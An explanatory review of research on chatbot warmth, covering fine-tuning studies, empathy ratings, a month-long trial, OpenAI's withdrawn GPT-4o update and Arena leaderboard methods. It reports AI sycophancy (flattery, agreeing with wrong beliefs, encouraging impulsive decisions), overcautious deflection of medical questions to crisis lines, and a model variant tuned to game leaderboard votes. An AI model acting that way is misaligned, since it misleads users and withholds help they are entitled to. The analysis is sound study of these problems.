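According to the article's abstract, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher. The average effect on plain questions was 7.4 points, so that range can't be the average. It probably describes particular models under particular conditions, since the losses in the article's charts are several times larger for Qwen 32B than for GPT-4o. In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote "up to 30% less accurate", which treats the top of the range as a maximum.

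### Cold versions and other controls

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so the researchers looked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals. Shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

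Instructing the original models to be warm also raised error rates in some cases, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. The increase reached 14 points for Qwen 32B when the user stated a wrong belief.

The strongest evidence that tone matters comes from cold versions of Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, described in Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). These versions were trained on the warm conversations after GPT-4o had removed the sympathy, encouragement and words such as "we", leaving direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. A figure caption in the preprint reversed the signs of these changes, but the text and caption agree in the journal version.

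The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in all conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. GPT-4o had rewritten both sets of training replies, so rewriting itself can't easily explain the gap. However, the cold replies were also meant to be more concise and direct, so the two sets differed in more than warmth.

Making the models colder mostly left their accuracy unchanged. Qwen 32B and GPT-4o stayed close to their original accuracy, while Llama 70B improved slightly. If raters' choices made a chatbot more distant, the main benefit would probably be avoiding the errors that come with a very warm style. The cold replies answered directly, so the result doesn't support cautious or evasive wording.

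### Is the warmth to blame?

None of these controls shows the effect of training on the same kind of conversations with their tone unchanged. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* added that comparison. The researchers collected a larger set of 15,870 ChatGPT conversations and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows the average change in accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and medical questions, calculated from the paper's results.

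| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |

Training on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much, on average, as training on the warm ones. The paper attributes much of the loss to a mismatch between the training data, which consists of long conversations, and the tests, which consist of single questions. A developer who fine-tuned a small model on such data and saw its accuracy fall by 6 points could easily blame the new tone for a loss that would have happened anyway.

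The two studies conflict less directly than their titles suggest. The critique didn't test the larger models for which Ibrahim and colleagues had trained cold versions. It also used multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues graded free-text answers. On their own multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth did little damage. Warmth may do more harm when a model writes a reply to someone than when it picks a multiple-choice answer. Training a larger model on the original replies, which neither study did, would help settle the question.

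The critique's own results also include some evidence against warmth. In another experiment, the researchers trained the same three models on 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely. One version used a warm tone throughout. The other used a direct tone for mathematics and logic, a firm tone for correcting users, a professional tone for medicine and safety, and a warm tone for emotional support.

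With this data, the warm version's accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and medical questions hardly changed. But on a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, the uniformly warm version's score fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models, while the score of the version with varied tones changed by −8, +20 and −6. The test has only 125 questions, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the warm version did worse than the varied one in all three models. The paper's claim that warmth is not the root cause therefore fits its results on factual knowledge better than those on honesty.

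The critics also question the measure of warmth. In the pairs of replies they compared, the GPT-2 measure gave the higher score to the one people found more empathetic only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A reply can sound friendly without showing much understanding of the user, so this result mainly counts against using the measure for empathy. It matters less for the finding about accuracy, because Ibrahim and colleagues also asked people whether the trained models sounded warmer.

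A small reinforcement learning experiment in the same paper is closer to how developers use reward models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B with a reward based mainly on another language model's empathy ratings. The trained model's score on a counselling test rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its accuracy on trivia and its honesty under pressure each fell by about 6 points. Its medical knowledge score rose by 2 points and its mathematics score didn't change. This was a single run with no human raters, and the trivia test accepted only exact matches, so a rephrased correct answer could count as wrong.

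### Warmth without agreement

When the same researchers told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 91.5% to 84.6%. When they told it to acknowledge feelings briefly in emotional conversations and otherwise answer directly, its accuracy was 90.4%. But with this selective instruction, the model scored lower on the counselling test than it did with no warmth instruction, so the instruction seems to have reduced sympathy even where it was appropriate.

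The effect also depended on the model. Instructing Llama 3.1 8B to be warm everywhere raised its accuracy in mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6% but lowered its accuracy in medical reasoning from 43.4% to 21.7%. The long prompt may have helped the model organise its work in mathematics. These reversals make it hard to claim that warmth generally helps or hurts accuracy.

A user's emotions can also make a model less useful when nobody has asked it to be warm. Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29% when the researchers added an emotional statement to each question. Llama sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. A similar reply to the frightened traveller would offer a helpline and leave out the fact about engines.

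The way warm training examples are written also affects safety. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that training on ordinary warm rewrites made two of four small models easier to trick into giving harmful answers. Training on warm, calming replies to sceptical or hostile user messages made all four models harder to trick, and they stayed warm.

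*FIGS* (2026) tested the reverse problem, whether demanding accuracy makes replies colder. It tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely too cold, and seven of the eight withheld appropriate validation in at most 5.5% of the conversations that tested for it. A prompt to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but seven withheld appropriate validation significantly more often. About half of these new failures were severe.

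A chatbot's emotional distance is therefore weak evidence that its raters liked distance. Its developer may have told it to be accurate, which may have made it colder as a side effect. In a smaller test with four models, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of them colder.

### People rate AI empathy highly but choose human empathy

Even if warmth reduces accuracy somewhat, it could still be worthwhile if it helps people. Much of the evidence that warmth helps comes from ratings. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) had 556 people read about someone's experience and compare replies to that person. The participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, including those from trained crisis responders.

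Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, also let participants choose whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI. In each round, participants read about a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to learn that their father had died, and imagined themselves in it. They then chose a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and received a reply from that source. In the last of four studies, participants described events from their own lives and later received replies written for them.

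| Study | Participants | Situations | Chose human empathy | AI replies' lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online | Imagined suffering | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Imagined suffering | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Imagined good and bad events, with selected human replies | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 online | Their own experiences | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The ratings in the first study combine several questions, while those in the others measure how empathetic each reply seemed. In all four studies, people chose human empathy more often but rated the AI replies higher. The AI replies also made them feel more heard. The AI's lead in ratings was much smaller when the human replies came from crisis responders or other people whose writing had already scored well, so part of its large lead in the first two studies came from comparing it with ordinary undergraduates.

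Participants rated only replies from the source they had just chosen. They might have picked the AI mainly when they expected it to do well, which could have raised its ratings. Preferences also varied, and about a quarter of participants in the first and last studies chose the AI most of the time. According to the researchers in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), people who used AI more often didn't tend to choose AI empathy more often.

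Participants chose before they saw any text, so their choices showed whom they wanted to hear from, while their ratings showed what they thought of the reply. Preference data is closer to the ratings, because raters also judge finished texts. Raters could prefer a sympathetic reply even if the user would rather get sympathy from a friend and just the facts from the chatbot. A high score for that reply would be evidence about its wording, but not about whether the user wanted comfort from a machine.

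These studies didn't include a cold reply, so they can't show how much people prefer warm chatbot replies to cold ones. They also recorded reactions straight after each reply, without checking whether anyone felt better later.

### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured some later effects in a randomised trial of 2,028 UK adults. Each participant was randomly assigned one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or public policy.

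The researchers created these versions by finding a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to seeking a relationship, then adding or subtracting different amounts of it. The warmer versions also joked, expressed simulated emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences, so the trial tested more than a sympathetic tone.

Participants rated their chatbot from 0 to 100 after every conversation. Averaged over the month, the warm versions scored 7.4 points higher than the cold ones for engagement and 5.4 points higher for likeability. Helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Whether people seem to favor warmth therefore depends on what researchers ask them. A developer using these participants' engagement ratings would have rewarded warmth, but the helpfulness ratings gave almost no reason to prefer either tone.

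The warm versions' lead in engagement fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth, as people tired of the warm chatbots and grew to like the cold ones more. Kirk and colleagues argue that preference data overstates how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot in the long run, because the data usually comes from brief encounters with a model. Moderate warmth was the most popular level.

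At the end of the month, participants who had used warm versions scored no better than those who had used cold ones on depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations. The warm versions improved mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

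People who used the warm versions also felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in future AI companionship. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Participants were ordinary adults following a set schedule, so the results may not apply to people who turn to a chatbot in distress. The trial also didn't measure whether the chatbots' answers were correct.

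Agreement can also affect how people treat others. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science*, in which validating replies changed people's judgments of responsibility and their intentions to repair a relationship. People still preferred the validating replies.

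## What votes and complaints about deployed chatbots show

Users' preference for replies that validate them may have shaped at least one widely used chatbot. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI withdrew an update to the chatbot's main model, GPT-4o, days after releasing it. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

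Evidence from released products is harder to interpret than evidence from experiments because users choose whether to give feedback and developers change several things at once.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written principles, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

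A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 points below a frank one, the model writes each half the time before training, and the penalty weight β is 0.1. The trained model then flatters in 5% of its replies. A change that favors flattery by 0.2 points raises this to 27%. A second change of the same size puts the flattering reply 0.1 points ahead and raises the share to 73%.

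OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the update. Results on its standard tests looked good, and a small number of users seemed to like the new version in a trial. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and how much people used the model. These measures are close to what the new signal rewarded, so good results on them were weak evidence that the replies had improved in any other way.

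Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The release finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

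OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This diagnosis fits the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which customers rewarded false claims about products they hadn't yet used. But someone could stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that always agreed with them, even if it didn't benefit them.

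OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to block a launch over problems with personality or honesty even when user trials look good. It still considers thumbs ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because a user may click it when a reply praises their plan, before they find out whether the plan works.

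The case is good evidence that users in a trial can approve of a model that its developer soon judges harmful. The evidence that thumbs data caused the problem is weaker. OpenAI described its assessment as preliminary and said only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It doesn't describe training a version with the other changes but without the thumbs signal, and comparing against that version would have isolated the signal's effect.

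### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Votes on Arena are public, unlike ChatGPT's thumbs data, so outsiders can examine what voters reward. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count toward the ranking. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to these votes, estimating a strength s for each language model instead of a score for each reply.

The operators, who then called the site Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction for style in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds four terms to the difference in strength:

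P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z terms compare the two replies' lengths and their numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. Each term is the difference between the two replies' values divided by the sum of those values, then rescaled. A gap of 20 tokens therefore produces a larger term when the replies are short: before rescaling, 0.33 for replies of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for replies of 520 and 500. The regression estimates the γ weights together with the models' strengths, so a model gets less credit for wins that the length or layout of its replies would predict.

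Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between equally strong models, a reply that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time, assuming that one rescaled unit is a standard deviation, as is usual. The table shows how the correction changed some models' ranks. Models whose scores were too close to separate shared a rank.

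| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The result depends on which features the operators count as style. Correcting only for length moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while correcting only for layout moved it to 8th. When the regression leaves out length, the weight on lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because replies with lists tend to be longer, so the regression attributes some of the effect of length to lists.

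A corrected rating is also an imperfect measure of substance. LMSYS points out that an answer may be long because it explains its reasoning, so the correction can remove credit that the model deserved. The operators planned randomised trials to separate the effects of style and substance. The effect of style may also depend on the setting. An August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that the ranking of models with web search would omit the correction by default, because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat.

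### How neutral replies fare in the votes

In April 2025, the operators extended the correction to tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how a language model sorted replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The matter-of-fact reply to the frightened traveller would count as neutral, which meant calm, factual and straightforward, with minimal emotion. The warm reply would probably count as positive, a category for friendly and supportive replies.

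| Tone of the other reply | How often the neutral reply won |
|---|---|
| Negative | 64% |
| Very negative | 46% |
| Positive | 41% |
| Very positive | 36% |

These voters did not favor neutral replies. Arena suggests that they may seem disengaged or unhelpful, especially for creative tasks. Very negative replies did surprisingly well, which Arena attributes to people who asked the chatbot to mock them. But the category also includes blunt corrections. In Arena's published example, the chatbot dismisses as nonsense a question about when someone carried Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge.

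The win rates exaggerate the effect of tone because they don't adjust for other differences between the replies. In the regression, which adjusts for length, layout, emojis and the models' overall strengths, a neutral tone has a weight of −0.026 and a very positive tone has a weight of +0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. Without length and layout in the regression, the weight for a neutral tone falls to −0.046, so some of the apparent advantage of cheerful replies comes from their length or formatting.

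Replies that differ in tone may also differ in correctness. LMArena's example of a neutral reply was supposed to be a ten-word sentence in which each word is one letter longer than the last, but it has nine words and doesn't follow the pattern. The example of a negative reply gets a riddle about sisters wrong. Two examples can't show whether neutral and negative replies contain more mistakes across the whole dataset, but if they do, voters could have rejected them for that reason.

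Arena also averages votes over a mix of requests, so its results can't show which reply a frightened person would choose. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 26% of prompts in mid-2025 involved coding and 12% involved creative writing.

### The Llama 4 dispute

When the operators corrected for tone as well as layout, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. The Llama model had already caused a dispute. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the experimental version reached second place in April 2025, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users then found that Meta's public version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. When Arena added the public version, it ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain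 Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta described the version as optimised for chat and said that the company experiments with many variants. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

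LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model's replies in them were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The emoticons probably won few votes, since the weight on emojis in the tone regression was close to zero (−0.004), and length is a likelier reason for the votes the model received.

A difference of 30 places suggests that tuning a model for conversation can win many votes. It doesn't show how much style contributed, because Meta may have changed other things too, and the statements from Meta and LMArena don't describe how Meta trained the experimental version. Meta could have used a reward model fitted to Arena votes or fine-tuned on chatty example replies.

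The dispute also drew attention to how companies test models before release. The critique *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that a company could gain more than 100 points by testing many variants privately and publishing the best. Arena replied that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. On the usual Elo scale, a model with an 11-point advantage would win 51.6% of comparisons against an otherwise equal model, compared with 64% for a 100-point advantage.

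New votes answer the objection about luck. If 50 variants are equally good, one will look best by chance, and later votes will correct its score. But variants can differ in style. Choosing the one that wins the most votes is then best-of-N sampling applied to whole models, with voters in place of the reward model. If voters like long replies and the wordiest variant wins, new votes will confirm its lead. The operators argued that any sizeable gain must come from a substantial improvement in the model, but this is true only if winning votes counts as improvement.

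Arena still lets companies test several variants. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants an early ranking to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until the model can be retested. Arena also gives companies conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models, so Arena's visitors influence training as well as rankings.

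### Votes compared with checked facts

In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Arena had search agents check more than two million claims from about 170,000 comparisons and estimate the probability that each was true. The reply whose claims are more likely to be true on average wins the factual comparison, by a margin that depends on the gap. Arena then finds the ratings that minimise

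(1 − w) · vote loss + w · factual loss

where each loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and w is 0.25.

Replies in ordinary chat contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% of all claims were true, which leaves about two false claims for every three replies. Across models, scores based on votes and scores based on facts had only a weak positive correlation. OpenAI's models generally rose or held steady as the weight on facts increased, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady.

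Li and colleagues found rank correlations of about 0.7 between Arena's rankings and tests with known answers. That seems to conflict with the finding above, but the two studies measure different kinds of correctness. A model can be good at solving hard problems and still give wrong dates in everyday replies. Voters can often see that a program doesn't run, but they can easily miss a wrong date in a fluent paragraph.

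The factual score is biased toward replies that say little. A reply without checkable claims ties with an accurate reply and beats an inaccurate one, so a model could do well by avoiding the question. Arena relies on the votes to prevent this. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes the checking as very pedantic and warns that a reply with many claims, 90% of them true, may help someone more than a short reply with no errors.

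Later the same month, Arena began using a reward model trained on its votes to rate new models before enough people had voted on them. Arena tested the method by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and having it rate models released afterwards. The resulting ranking correlated with the one from human votes at above 0.98. Arena's private reward model had predicted only about 74% of individual votes on everyday requests in the test by Li and colleagues, but many of those errors cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

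A reward model can therefore predict almost exactly which chatbots voters will favor, but those votes are weak evidence of which chatbots make fewer false claims. The model's accuracy may not last. Arena calls human preferences a moving target and has to keep adding recent votes to the training data.

Factors unrelated to either reply also affect votes. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. It found that these voters favored the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both effects the same way it corrects for style.

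### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that ChatGPT had become cold. Four months earlier, the company had withdrawn an update for being too flattering. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of these reactions by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Replika, a companionship app, from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. Replika's update, in February 2023, abruptly removed erotic roleplay after an Italian regulator raised concerns about children.

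Negative posts rose from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum and from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common, with people writing that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 15% of the posts about such a loss on the ChatGPT forum, and 20% on the Replika forum, also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope", which do not establish a diagnosis.

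The percentages are shares of posts, not people. If a forum had 1,000 posts before the update, 200 of them negative, then 194 additional complaints would raise the negative share to 33% even if everyone else kept posting as before. De Freitas also cautions that Reddit users choose to take part and are more likely to be heavy users. He expects their reactions to be more extreme than the average person's.

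It's also unclear how much of the distress was about warmth. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every day for a year may be upset by any sudden change in its personality, so an update that made a familiar, reserved chatbot much warmer could also cause grief. The study had no such update for comparison, and the Replika update removed a feature as well as changing the tone.

People who post about losing a chatbot have usually used it for longer than paid raters have, and they choose to give their opinion. A paid rater usually has no history with either model, while the people on the ChatGPT forum were comparing GPT-5 with months of conversations they remembered. They had also kept using GPT-4o, and people who disliked its manner may have left or never joined the forum. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which randomly assigned people to chatbots, the warm versions lost much of their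 lead over a month. Both results could be right if most people tire of a very warm chatbot and a minority becomes attached to it.

This minority matters to developers even if its views are unusual. Boles cites a poll in which 27% of Americans used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice or companionship. A reward model trained on average preferences could miss the harm that an abrupt change in a chatbot does to some of these people, because no single comparison of two replies shows the change.

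The complaints don't show why GPT-5 sounded colder. Boles writes that the update reportedly made the model less sycophantic as well as colder, so the new tone may have been a side effect of correcting the earlier flattery. Users couldn't tell whether OpenAI chose the colder tone or raters had rewarded it. Finding out would require the reward signals for both models and their weights, along with scores for warm and cool versions of the same replies.
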